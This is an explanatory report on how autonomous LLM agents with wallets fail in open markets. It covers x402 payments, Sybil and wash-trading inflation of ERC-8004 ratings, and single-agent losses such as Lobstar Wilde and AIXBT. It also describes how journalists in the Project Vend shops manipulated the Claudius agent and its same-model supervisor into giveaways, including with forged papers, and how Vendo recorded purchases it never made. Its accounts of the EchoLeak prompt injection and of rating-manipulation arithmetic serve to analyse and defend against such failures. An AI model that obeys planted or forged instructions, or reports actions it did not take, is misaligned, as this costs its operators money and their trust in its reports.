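# Documented failures of autonomous LLM agents interacting in open economic environments

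## Agents with wallets, and how to tell whose failure it was

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to choose actions and carry them out through tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment wallet. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for it. Since 2025, operators have used agents in markets to buy data, trade digital tokens, rate sellers and bargain on someone's behalf. Many of these markets let any person or program take part without applying. Researchers, platforms and journalists have documented several kinds of failure in these markets, including fabricated ratings, locked accounts and lost money.

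A failure in one of these markets may not be caused by agents interacting with each other, though that interaction is easy to blame because it is new. An agent that misreads a price would have misread it when dealing with people too, and what looks like many agents may be one person with many accounts. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of how a language model comes to spend money.

### How an agent comes to spend money

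*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model takes in text and puts out text. The harness is ordinary software that runs the model in a loop, turning each output into an action and feeding the result back as input. The scaffold supplies the tools and often a memory, a store of notes from earlier steps that the software can include in later input.

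ElizaOS, an open-source framework that many crypto projects use, is an example of the loop applied to trading. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) describes how each incoming message triggers a fixed sequence. Components called providers insert wallet balances, price feeds and past conversation into the prompt. The model then selects from a list of available actions, such as swapping one token for another, and components called evaluators update the memory afterwards. The core software does not include trading, so the developer has to add it from a registry of more than 90 optional plugins. Without such a plugin, an agent can discuss trades but cannot make them.

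A wallet is a pair of cryptographic keys. The public key yields an address to which anyone can send money, and the private key signs payments out of it. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, calls the private key a bearer asset because, like cash, it gives control to whoever holds it, whereas a company can restrict or cancel the access key to an ordinary web service. Some agents only read the blockchain, which is a public ledger of transactions. Others draft transactions for someone else to approve, and some sign on their own. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2026) lists several toolkits for agents that sign on their own, including AgentKit from the crypto exchange Coinbase, which lets an agent create a wallet, transfer tokens and publish programs that run on the blockchain. A bad transaction is more serious than a bad request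 to a weather service, which only returns a wrong forecast, because nobody can reverse a transaction on the blockchain.

x402 is the most widely used payment protocol for small purchases. It is named after "402 Payment Required", a long-dormant HTTP status code. Cloudflare's *x402* guide for developers describes how a purchase works. The buyer's software requests a file or service, and the seller's server responds with the code 402, a price, the token it accepts and a payment address. The token is usually USDC, a stablecoin whose issuer aims to keep it worth one dollar. The buyer's software signs a payment and repeats the request with the signature. The server usually has a third party, called a facilitator, check the signature and submit the payment to the blockchain. The server then delivers the file or service. The buyer doesn't need to open an account or log in. According to Cloudflare,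 the buyer may be an AI agent, an app operated by a person or any other program.

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research arm of USDC's issuer Circle, collected 66.1 million x402 payments made on 16 blockchains between 23 March and 26 August 2026. They totalled only $6.1 million, with a median payment of one cent. The payments came from 162,882 buyer addresses, which is not a reliable count of buyers.

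### What makes a market open

An open market lets anyone in, lets the same party in many times over, and has no operator common to all its agents.

Wallets let agents enter these markets freely. Banks require a passport or a company registration, which a program cannot have. *The Agent Economy* (2026) explains that on a blockchain, anyone who generates a key pair can hold an identity, sign transactions and take part without government approval or a sponsor. Sellers can enter as easily as buyers because, as Ramji and colleagues point out, anyone can list a service under any description.

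Creating a second key pair is as easy as creating the first, so one party can control many wallets. Ramji and colleagues show how little it costs to trade with oneself. Sending an amount *w* to a stranger costs *w* + ε, where ε is the network fee for one transaction. Sending it to another of one's own addresses costs only ε, because the sender still has the money. Someone with a thousand wallets can therefore pass the same dollar between them and produce a thousand apparent sales for the price of the fees. Accounts that look independent but are controlled by one party are called Sybil identities. *AgentValve* (2026) describes how they can be used to coordinate favourable feedback and inflate a seller's reputation. ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents and recording their reputations on a blockchain, lists this manipulation as a risk.

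The lack of a common operator matters most after something goes wrong. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. In some deployments, one company runs every agent and can inspect and stop them all. In others, several organisations join under agreed rules. In an open environment, the agents share no framework, and an agent's operator may not know who runs the other side, or whether the other side is an agent at all. A website with an owner can still be open in this sense, and Moltbook, a forum for agents, is the best-known case.

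Reid and colleagues talked to companies in mid-2026 and found that most businesses still kept their agents out of open markets. These businesses used agents internally or gave them narrow scripts for dealing with customers, while consumers, who didn't need anyone's permission, ran agents with much wider scope. Documented failures in open markets therefore come disproportionately from crypto projects, hobbyists and researchers.

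*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper largely from Google DeepMind, uses "permeability" to describe whether events inside a market reach the rest of the economy. This is separate from openness, which concerns who may enter. Nothing crosses the boundary of an impermeable agent economy. For example, agents might trade tokens that nobody can exchange for dollars, so a crash would have no effect outside the experiment. In a permeable economy, outsiders trade with the agents and losses pass through to people. The paper also distinguishes intentional economies, built for a purpose such as safe testing, from emergent ones, which arise as a by-product of agent adoption. An economy that is both emergent and fully permeable amounts to agents joining the human economy.

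Tomašev and colleagues expected that outcome by default. Permeability results from many separate choices, so no single actor can set it, and closing the boundary would take collective action. They also thought a completely sealed economy would be useless, so it could only be partly insulated, for instance by giving agents a separate currency. They worried most about contagion. Automated trading is thought to have set off the sudden market collapse known as the 2010 "flash crash", and they argued that a similar event among agents could spill over into the real economy. This was a warning based on an analogy with much simpler programs, not a report of something that had happened.

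x402 payments are at the permeable end because agents spend the same stablecoins as everyone else. A simulated market is at the other end. Its failures cost nobody money and outside fraudsters cannot enter it, so applying its results to a live market requires further argument.

### The replacement test

There are good general reasons to expect some failures to belong to a group of agents rather than to any one member. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Reid and colleagues argue that a system of agents can fail differently from its individual members. They add that many of the failures they examine are single-agent failures that spread or grow when agents interact. These general claims don't establish whether a particular failure came from one agent or from the group.

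A failure is a single-agent failure if it would still have happened with every other agent replaced by a person or a fixed script. If it would not have, or if many agents failed at once, the next question is whether the agents reacted to one another or only shared a cause. It is an interaction failure if it required agents to respond to one another, directly or through a shared market or rating system. It is a common-cause failure if the agents made the same mistake at the same time because they shared a model, a prompt or a data feed. Reid and colleagues give the reason to expect common-cause failures: operators can start many copies of an agent from one specification, and a flaw in the specification then appears identically in every copy. The last question is whether the many agents had one owner.

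The fixed script has to follow from what the other parties set out to do before the event. If it copied what they ended up doing, the agent would receive exactly the same inputs as it did on the day, and every failure would still occur. Replacing the other parties with people is harder to imagine, because people follow crowds too. In those cases, the script settles the question. If orders fixed in advance would have prevented the loss, the loss required participants who respond to one another, whether or not humans would have responded in the same way.

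The closest published method to the replacement test comes from research on teams of agents that work together on one task. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) defines an agent's error at a given step as "decisive" if correcting it would turn the failed run into a success. If several errors qualify, the earliest counts as the cause. This works for a team with a shared goal and a complete log. In a market, there is no shared goal, one side's correct move may be the other side's loss, and no one has the complete log. The replacement test therefore changes which other agents an agent deals with, rather than correcting the agent's own steps.

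Both tests are easier to describe than to run. In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), a language model reads the log and infers which step, if corrected, would have reversed the outcome, but nobody makes the correction to check. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) does intervene, by resampling a step from the same model and measuring how much the distribution of outcomes changes. Investigators can seldom do this in an open market because they don't control the other agents and can't restore the earlier prices. For real incidents, the replacement test therefore relies on inference from the evidence, which is sometimes inconclusive.

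### One loss, three explanations

In a hypothetical case, a bakery gives an agent $500 in stablecoins and tells it to buy a forecast of flour prices from a market that any agent can join. The agent pays $400 for a file that turns out to be useless. That same morning, the seller also receives $400 from each of sixty other wallets.

In the first variant, the file is a sound forecast for another country. The sixty other buyers do business there and are satisfied with it, but the bakery's agent overlooked one line in the listing. The bakery would still lose its $400 if the other buyers were replaced with sixty scripts with standing orders, so this is a single-agent failure even though other agents were present.

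In the second case, the file is worthless to everybody. All sixty-one agents run on the same model and judge sellers from the same data feed, which that morning gives this seller a perfect score by mistake. None of them can see what the others buy. If people with their own sources of information replaced the other sixty agents, the bakery would still lose its $400, but most of those people would keep their money and the total loss would be well below $24,400. The test can give different answers for the bakery's loss and the market's loss, so the failure has to be named before the test is run. The market's loss is a common-cause failure, since the agents shared a model and a faulty feed and did not react to one another.

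In the third variant, the market ranks sellers by the number of buyers in the past hour, and each agent buys from the top seller. A few chance purchases early on put the seller in first place, and each agent that follows the ranking helps keep it there. If the other sixty agents had used shopping lists drawn up the day before, the run on this seller would not have started, and the bakery's agent would have bought elsewhere. This is therefore an interaction failure, even though the agents sent each other no messages.

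Suppose instead that the first twenty wallets belonged to the seller. Buying from oneself through other accounts to look popular is called wash trading. The seller had planned those twenty purchases, so a fixed script would have made them too. If they were enough to put the seller on top when the bakery's agent looked, the bakery's loss would still have happened with scripts in place of the other agents. That makes it a single-agent failure again, because one agent trusted a ranking that one fraudster had rigged, and the forty other independent buyers were victims too. Interaction is part of the explanation only if the seller needed those victims' purchases to stay on top.

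### What a ledger leaves out

The blockchain records the same sixty-one payments of $400 to one address in every version of the bakery's story. A valid signature proves that someone or something with access to the private key approved the payment, but it doesn't show whether a model selected the purchase, a timer triggered it, or the owner pressed a button.

Yu and colleagues tried to find out how many of the products sold as trading agents actually trade. From about 1,900 crypto projects labelled as AI, they identified 1,035 presented as trading or investment agents and chose ten for close study, favouring the largest of each type. Three of the ten traded with pooled funds, two put money into passive schemes such as lending for a yield, and five gave advice or simulated trades. Only four had public wallet addresses, and even for those the researchers could not establish whether software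 or a person had initiated the transactions.

Yu and colleagues do not estimate a rate for the whole market, and ten hand-picked projects could not yield one. Their interviews suggest the same thing, however. Core contributors to Virtuals Protocol, a platform on which developers had launched more than 17,000 agents by September 2025, said that most were basic connections to other services and that few did anything advanced. The ElizaOS team said that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight. Both teams had commercial reasons to say the opposite, which makes their admissions more credible.

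Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a public following, was the most famous agent of the period and fits the pattern. It received a wallet containing a token called GOAT and promoted the token, and its holding rose above $1 million. Marino and Juels cite it as the leading example of an AI agent with cryptocurrency. Yu and colleagues class it as a source of investment advice. They found posts that described trades but no wallet address at which to check them, so the public could see only the agent's promotion.

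Caution is also needed in attributing the study's largest loss to AI agents. For eleven projects on the Solana blockchain, Yu and colleagues compared each project's treasury, the money its agent supposedly manages, with the results of people who had bought the project's own token. At the end of February 2026, the treasuries showed a combined gain of $34.3 million, counting unsold tokens at their quoted price, while the 925,323 wallets that had held the projects' tokens were down a combined $191.7 million. The estimate of holders' losses uses daily balances, so it treats gifts and transfers as purchases, but it is hard to doubt that holders lost money overall, because the tokens had fallen an average of 93% from their peaks. The tokens' prices followed enthusiasm for AI and bore little relation to what the treasuries did. Truth Terminal's treasury, for example, lost money while its token holders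 came out ahead. Holders could have had much the same results if a fixed script had managed each treasury.

A ledger is no better at revealing ownership. An x402 payment shows at least two addresses on the buyer's side, the signing wallet's and that of the facilitator that submits the transaction. It does not show the operator behind them, who may control thousands of wallets. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) adds that the payment looks exactly like any other authorised USDC transfer, so an observer cannot even be certain that x402 was used.

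*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tried to identify the wallets' owners by tracing where each buyer's wallet got its funds and where each seller's wallet sent its takings. It covered 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, made over the 280 days to 23 June 2026 on Base, one of the main blockchains for the protocol. In 21.20% of the payments, a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop that no money left. Another 63.78% stayed within a cluster of wallets that shared a source of funds or a telltale pattern in their addresses. Only 15.02% reached a party outside any cluster that the researchers could identify. Most of the payments are therefore not evidence of independent agents buying from independent sellers, and Ramji and colleagues' 162,882 buyer addresses need the same caution.

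Ling and colleagues say that shared funding does not by itself prove that wallets have a single owner. A company that manages its customers' agents may top up all their wallets from one account, which looks the same on the ledger as a fraudster funding a fleet. Regular timing and identical small amounts are also weak evidence, since honest agents pay this way too. It is stronger evidence when a seller returns its takings to the account that funded its buyers, because an ordinary sale requires no such transfer. For the large middle group, the researchers therefore claim only that the payments were internal to a cluster, and leave open who controlled it.

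### Grades of evidence

Sources on agent failures differ in how directly they document the event and in which parts of the replacement test they can be used to answer. The table lists them from strongest to weakest evidence that something happened in a real market.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public ledgers and operators' logs | A ledger fixes what moved, when, and between which addresses. A log shows what the agent read and put out before it acted. | A ledger alone leaves open who decided and who owned the wallets. Logs are seldom public. |
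| Outside measurement of a live market | Patterns across many accounts, such as common funding, copied text or identical timing | Ownership and intent, except by inference |
| Staged tests on live platforms | That a failure can occur under a real platform's rules | How often it occurs when nobody stages it |
| Simulations | Cause, because researchers can swap the agents and run the market again | Whether it happens where strangers can enter and the money is real |
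| Press stories with no primary record | That somebody reported an event | Nearly everything about its cause |

The order would change if the only question were cause. A simulation is poor evidence that anyone has been affected in the real world, but it is the only setting where researchers can run the replacement test in full. Ledgers record real losses but don't allow the full test. The strongest cases have both a record of real losses and an experiment that isolates the mechanism.

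Press reports rank last because they leave out material that could identify a cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) examined the public databases of AI incidents, which draw on news articles and voluntary submissions. These databases lack activity logs, documentation of the exact system and its recent changes, and details of the tools that the agent used. Activity logs matter most for deciding who was acting because, as *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) points out, they can tie an agent's behaviour to a particular user's choices. Even when a full log includes the reasoning that the model wrote out before acting, that text does not always reflect the process that produced the action.

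EchoLeak, a flaw that security researchers found in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant, shows how hard it is to explain a failure without such records. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Planting text so that an agent reads it and treats it as an instruction is called prompt injection. Microsoft fixed the flaw and published an advisory, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public material whether the assistant had failed to recognise the hidden text as hostile or had recognised it and complied anyway. That case involved one agent, one company and a cooperative disclosure. In an open market, many operators hold the logs, some of them anonymous, and the logs are not kept for long. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept a model's inputs and outputs for 30 days by default.

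## Money lost by one agent acting alone

On 22 February 2026, Lobstar Wilde, an agent with a crypto wallet and an account on the social network X, tried to give a stranger about $300 worth of tokens and instead sent some 52 million tokens, with a quoted value of several hundred thousand dollars. The fullest account is *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by the agent's owner, Nick Pash, an OpenAI engineer known online as pashpashpash. It describes what the agent read and did before the loss, which owners seldom publish.

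### How Lobstar Wilde gave away its tokens

Pash ran the agent on OpenClaw, software that people use to run their own agents. He gave it an X account, access to trading services and a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. He wrote in his launch post, quoted by the crypto news site HODL FM, that he had told it to "make no mistakes". Strangers soon created a token called LOBSTAR, directed its trading fees to the agent's wallet and gave the wallet 5% of the supply. When people begged the agent for money on X, it routinely bought a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, sent them the tokens and posted a mocking comment.

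OpenClaw keeps an agent's knowledge mainly in the current conversation, which the model sees each time it produces an output, and in files on disk, which the software inserts into the prompt at the start of every session. When a conversation grows too long, OpenClaw prompts the model to save anything important to the files, then replaces the older messages with a summary.

The model generated a tool call in which the tool's name exceeded the provider's 200-character limit. The faulty message stayed in the conversation, so the provider rejected every later request that contained it, and the agent stalled for more than six hours. Pash tried to have the conversation summarised, but that also required a successful request to the model. The step that saves knowledge to disk never ran, because it starts only when a conversation nears its maximum length. Pash had to open a new session.

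The new session loaded the files, which contained the agent's personality, its notes and a description of its tools, but not its balance. The agent had learned of the 52 million tokens only by checking its wallet during the old conversation, and it had never written the number down. Pash told it to catch up by reading its past conversations. It picked up its old habits from them, including the gifts to beggars, but did not learn how many tokens it held.

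An X user called Treasure David then asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR and checked its balance only after the purchase. According to Pash, it mistook the 52 million tokens in the wallet for the ones it had just bought and sent them all.

Pash attributes the loss to the limit on the length of a tool name, which is correct if the cause is the earliest decisive error. But that definition doesn't help much in preventing future losses, because sessions will always crash for some reason. A crash does little harm if the agent then looks up what it needs to know. Here it could easily have done so on the blockchain, which showed the balance before the purchase and the number of tokens bought. Checking the price would also have exposed the mistake, since the wallet held roughly 800 to 1,500 times what $300 could buy. The weakness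 was in the agent's operating layer, meaning the prompts, settings, checks, limits and everything else except the model between a user's instruction and the executed action. No check compared the transfer amount with the purchase amount, and no cap stopped a transfer of that size.

Under the replacement test, this was a single-agent failure, because a script that posted the same plea for 4 SOL would have received the same 52 million tokens. Treasure David's story may well have been false, but that does not explain the loss, because he asked for $320 and the agent understood him. The OECD incident monitor's AI-generated entry, *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, wrongly attributes the loss to a misread request. In Pash's account, the agent misread its own wallet.

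### What the tokens were worth

Reported losses range from $250,000 to $450,000. The lowest figure comes from the agent's own post about the mistake, quoted by the crypto news site ForkLog. *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile* (Godbole, 2026) reports that the transaction the agent showed on X listed a value of $441,788, which is rounded up in Pash's title. All of these are paper values, calculated by multiplying the number of tokens by the last quoted price.

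Treasure David sold the tokens immediately for about $40,000, which was 16% of their lowest paper value and 9% of their highest. There were few buyers, so his sale drove the price down as it went through. A slower sale might have brought in more, but it was unlikely to fetch the full quoted price because he was selling a twentieth of all the tokens in existence.

Although the headline loss was $450,000, the transfer cost Pash only the $300 purchase, because the tokens were a gift from strangers. The attention then brought in traders. Godbole found the price of LOBSTAR up 32% over 24 hours, and every trade paid a fee into the agent's wallet. By Pash's count, the wallet held more than $300,000 at the end of the day, so the event may have left him richer, although part of that amount may be paper value too.

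### A slipped decimal point or a publicity stunt

An X user called Branch, cited by ForkLog, suggested another explanation, that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but misread the raw number that trading software returned and sent 52.439 million. The arithmetic is plausible, because 52,439 tokens were worth between $250 and $450 at the quoted prices, close to the $320 that Treasure David had asked for.

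But the transfer sent all the LOBSTAR in the wallet. If the agent had multiplied its intended gift by a thousand, the result would have matched its exact balance only by coincidence, while under Pash's explanation it would be expected to send everything. Pash could also read the agent's session, while Branch was guessing without access to it. Both explanations could be partly right. The agent may have read its whole balance with the decimal point in the wrong place, which would explain why it mistook 52 million tokens for a $300 purchase. Only the session log could show whether this happened. In either case, no other agent contributed to the mistake.

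Some X users suspected that Pash had staged the incident. He had a motive, since the fees went to his agent's wallet. The evidence Godbole reports is that the recipient sold quickly and moved the proceeds to a second wallet that already held $50,000. This suggests that the man begging for $320 did not need it, but it doesn't connect him to Pash. Stronger evidence would be a flow of money between the two men's wallets, of the kind that Ling and colleagues looked for in x402 payments, but nobody has produced any. Pash's account is also detailed and unflattering to the software he was using, so an honest mistake is the more likely explanation. If he did stage it, the case would not count as an agent failure, because the agent would have done what its owner wanted.

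### AIXBT: persuasion or a break-in

On 18 March 2025, AIXBT, an agent that posts commentary on crypto markets, lost about 55.5 ETH (Ethereum's currency), worth roughly $106,000. Accounts disagree about whether somebody talked the agent into sending the money or broke into its control panel.

Reports disagree about how the AI crypto bot AIXBT lost its ETH. In The Block's same-day report, *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025), the operator, 0rxbt, called the incident a "dashboard access hack" and said that the losses were "not a result of agent manipulation". The article also suggests that the attacker coaxed the agent through a series of social media posts, but acknowledges that no detailed technical breakdown existed. *AI Trading Bot Manipulated Into Six-Figure Loss*, published later by the security company PointGuard AI, says that attackers manipulated the agent with repeated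 messages and that no one stole credentials or breached a system.

The operator's version has better support. 0rxbt had access to the servers, and PointGuard AI offers no log or message to back up its denial. 0rxbt's team then paused the dashboard, changed servers and moved its cryptographic keys, which fits a break-in and would not stop an agent from obeying a persuasive post. Both parties had something to gain from their version. PointGuard AI sells protection against manipulated agents, and 0rxbt had a token that fell 21% that day. Admitting that any stranger could persuade the agent to hand over its money would probably have hurt the token more.

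The confusion may come from a detail reported by The Block, that AIXBT sent the money after two "malicious replies" prompted it to. An intruder with control of the dashboard could have entered those replies there. The text would then have triggered the transfers, but the attacker would have had to break in first to supply it. This is the most likely explanation, but without a technical report it remains an inference.

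The replacement test gives the same result whether the attacker used public posts or the dashboard, because the attacker could have been a person or a script and no other agent played a part. The attack route does affect how much of the blame belongs to the language model. If the attacker used public posts, the model failed to tell a stranger's request from its operator's instruction. If the attacker used the dashboard, this was mostly an ordinary computer intrusion, and a simple payment program behind the same dashboard could have lost the money too.

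### The shop in Anthropic's office

Losses from persuasion alone, without any break-in, are much better documented in a series of small shops run by agents. In early 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, put an agent in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in a trial called Project Vend. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shelves.

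The customers were Anthropic employees, and they started trying to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. It refused to order dangerous items. But according to Anthropic, employees talked it into offering numerous discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted, and it gave some items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. When one employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic employees made little sense when they were 99% of the customers, Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

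Claudius also lost money without anyone persuading it to. After a joke request for a tungsten cube, other customers wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's net worth fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large number of cubes and priced them below what it had paid. For a time, it also told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It passed up an easy profit when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that sold online for $15, replying only that it would keep the request in mind.

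Anthropic attributes much of this to the model's training as a helpful assistant, which made it too willing to agree to requests. The shop lost money over the trial. The trial involved only one agent, so none of the failures came from agents interacting. It was not an open market either, because all the customers were colleagues. Their tricks show that persuasion works, but the trial doesn't measure how often strangers with more to gain would try it.

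### A supervisor built on the same model

For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs added a "CEO" agent called Seymour Cash to keep Claudius in check. It set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. They also gave Claudius newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5), customer-tracking software, a web browser, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. A third agent designed and ordered custom merchandise. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

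The supervisor probably deserves little of the credit. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But it also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which gave up revenue too. It refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius to treat a customer leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started to make money in spite of the supervisor.

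Anthropic's explanation is that both agents ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots. One customer asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius saw no problem, and Seymour Cash, the CEO agent supervising it, called the idea brilliant and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 each. An employee then told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures, and Seymour Cash cancelled the deal. Many human managers would not have known about that law either, but a second opinion from the same model was especially unlikely to catch what the first had missed.

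Fixed procedures helped more. Anthropic had Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request, which raised its prices and made its promises more realistic. The separate merchandise agent also succeeded, possibly because its job did not overlap with Claudius's. The size of each effect is uncertain because Anthropic made these changes, and also changed the models, during one continuous trial in which employees gradually tired of asking for discounts. The poor opinion of the supervisor is based more on its record of approvals than on a controlled comparison.

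The second phase did produce one failure that needed two agents. Anthropic's staff sometimes found in the morning that Claudius and Seymour Cash had exchanged increasingly excited messages all night about "eternal transcendence". This was an interaction failure, because a script sending out sales targets in Seymour Cash's place would not have drawn Claudius into such an exchange. Anthropic reports no loss of money from it, and stricter prompts stopped it.

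### The newsroom shop

Anthropic then let journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* test the shop in their newsroom. Wilkins gives a detailed second-hand account in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine*. Claudius started with $1,000 and instructions to make a profit. At first a person approved its orders, but later it could spend up to $80 at a time without approval. It firmly refused early requests for a PlayStation 5.

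Claudius began to give in after about 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. One reporter, Katherine Long, sent around 140 messages and persuaded it to hold a two-hour event at which everything was free. Another journalist then convinced it that charging for goods broke company policy, and prices stayed at zero. Claudius later ordered wine, a live fish and the PlayStation after all. A PlayStation costs several times the $80 limit, so that order presumably needed a person's approval or a higher limit, and the agent may not have been solely to blame.

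Seymour Cash intervened and stopped the giveaway. Long responded with forged documents in which a board suspended the CEO's powers and all profit-making activity. Wilkins writes that Seymour Cash resisted for a while before giving in, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5* reports that both agents accepted the papers without question. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) also reports that the journalists talked prices down to zero twice, the second time with the forged papers. The trial ended after three weeks with the shop more than $1,000 in debt.

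Under the replacement test, only the first giveaway was a single-agent failure, since Claudius gave in to people before its supervisor stepped in. The second would not have happened if the supervisor had been a fixed script that kept prices above cost, because a forged letter could not have changed the script's behavior. The same forgery deceived two agents built on the same model, which again points to a common cause. Interaction may have contributed if Claudius argued the journalists' case to its supervisor, which could be checked in the full message log.

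Supervision therefore delayed the newsroom shop's failure but did not prevent it. Long had to defeat a second agent, but the same method worked on both. The Decoder suggests that Claudius may also have stopped following its own rules because the long chat histories overloaded its context window, the limited amount of text that a model can process at once. If so, the 140 messages may have crowded out the agent's instructions as well as wearing down its resistance.

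### Later shops and the problem of memory

A later agent from Andon Labs resisted a trick similar to the one that had fooled both newsroom agents. In mid-2026, about 25 editors and reporters from *Fortune* tested Vendo, an agent meant to buy supplies for a conference. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how one editor forged a letter on hotel stationery that named senior staff and said a request had been officially approved. Vendo refused the request, and it also refused to buy firearms and marijuana. One failed forgery in a short test is weak evidence that Vendo was harder to fool, compared with three weeks of pressure from 70 journalists in an earlier test.

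Vendo's record-keeping was worse. With dozens of requests coming in at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time. Like Lobstar Wilde, which had no record of tokens it owned, Vendo relied on an internal record that no longer matched reality. Checking the wallet or the order history would have corrected these errors. The first Claudius had a related limitation. The shop's full history would not fit into the model's context window, so Anthropic gave it a tool for writing down balances. Vendo's false entries show that such notes are unreliable unless the agent checks them.

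Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told *Fortune* that he doubted humans could do much better at running a vending machine, but acknowledged that shops and cafés were harder. His company's store in San Francisco, which an agent called Luna manages, supports his point about shops. The headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which summarises a local reporter's visit in September, describes the store as having no customers and losing money fast. A single visit does not show why, and shops can fail for many reasons unrelated to AI.

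Luna also had trouble with its memory. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written the store's policy itself, but someone had to remind it of the rules before it acted. Its case suggests that a note on disk helps only if the agent reads it before deciding, so a note alone might not have saved Lobstar Wilde's tokens.

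## Ratings fabricated by groups of agents

The failures of Lobstar Wilde and Vendo involved their own records, but an agent that shops in an open market also relies on records that strangers write, chiefly ratings and sales counts. Anyone with enough wallets can write these. In the first months of 2026, wallets with shared sources of funds wrote more than 90% of the ratings on two of the largest public registries of agents. Over the same period, a small marketplace discovered that 96% of its sales were apparently made by one seller to itself. It is much less certain that language models were involved in either case.

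### How ERC-8004 records a reputation

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard for agents that have to deal with strangers. It consists of three public registries, each a program on a blockchain. The identity and reputation registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and a few days later on BNB Smart Chain and Base, two blockchains with lower fees.

The identity registry gives each agent a number and a token that shows who owns it. The token can link to a registration file in which the owner names the agent, describes what it does and lists the addresses of its services, but the owner may leave the link empty. The registry does not check that an entry corresponds to a language model or to any working software.

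Each feedback record in the reputation registry contains the agent's number, the reviewer's wallet address, a score, the number of decimal places in the score and two optional tags that name what the score measures, such as "uptime". The reviewer can attach a link to a longer file, which may include proof of payment or the identifier of a completed task. The registry does not require or check this evidence.

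The validation registry was meant to provide more reliable evidence than opinions. Independent checkers would record whether an agent had done its work properly, for instance by repeating the job with their own money at stake. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, the first study to cover several blockchains, found no working validation registry on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain or Base by 13 May 2026. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) omits validation because there was so little to record. Buyers therefore had to rely on ratings alone.

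The reputation registry accepts ratings of an agent from any wallet except the one that owns the agent and those the owner has authorised to manage it. But it checks only addresses, so an owner can send a few cents for fees to a second wallet and rate the agent from there.

As another safeguard, early drafts required the rated agent to sign a permission for each reviewer. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, kept this requirement but acknowledged that it was only a partial defence, since an agent's owner will sign for their own wallets. The registry that went live doesn't require permission. That change let dissatisfied customers leave bad reviews without the seller's consent, but it also let anyone rate thousands of agents that had never asked to be rated.

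The registry has no official score for an agent. Software that requests an average must specify which reviewers to count, and the designers expected other services to identify trustworthy reviewers. The 2026 study found that no such services existed yet.

### What one top score can do

Suppose a buyer's software accepts only agents with an average rating of at least 90. An agent with a single rating of 80 needs one rating of 100 to qualify, since (80 + 100) / 2 = 90. An agent with ten ratings of 80 needs ten ratings of 100, because each has less effect on the average, and the first raises it only to 81.8. In general, an agent with *n* ratings averaging *m* needs *n*(90 − *m*) / 10 ratings of 100.

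Most agents had very few ratings. Rated agents averaged two records each on Ethereum and about four on Base. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, one top score was enough to raise the median rated agent above 90 on all three blockchains. The median fee for submitting a record was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base.

If software takes a plain average of ratings, a single record can outweigh many honest ones, because the registry accepts scores far outside the range from 0 to 100. For an agent with *n* records averaging *m*, one more record with the value (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm* moves the average to any target *t*. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 records averaging 99.9, and a single score of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero.

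This second attack seems to have remained hypothetical. The researchers found 784 records on Base with scores outside the normal range, but in 730 of them reviewers had entered revenue figures in the score field. Software can also block the attack by ignoring impossible scores, but it cannot so easily filter out a plausible score of 100 from a new wallet.

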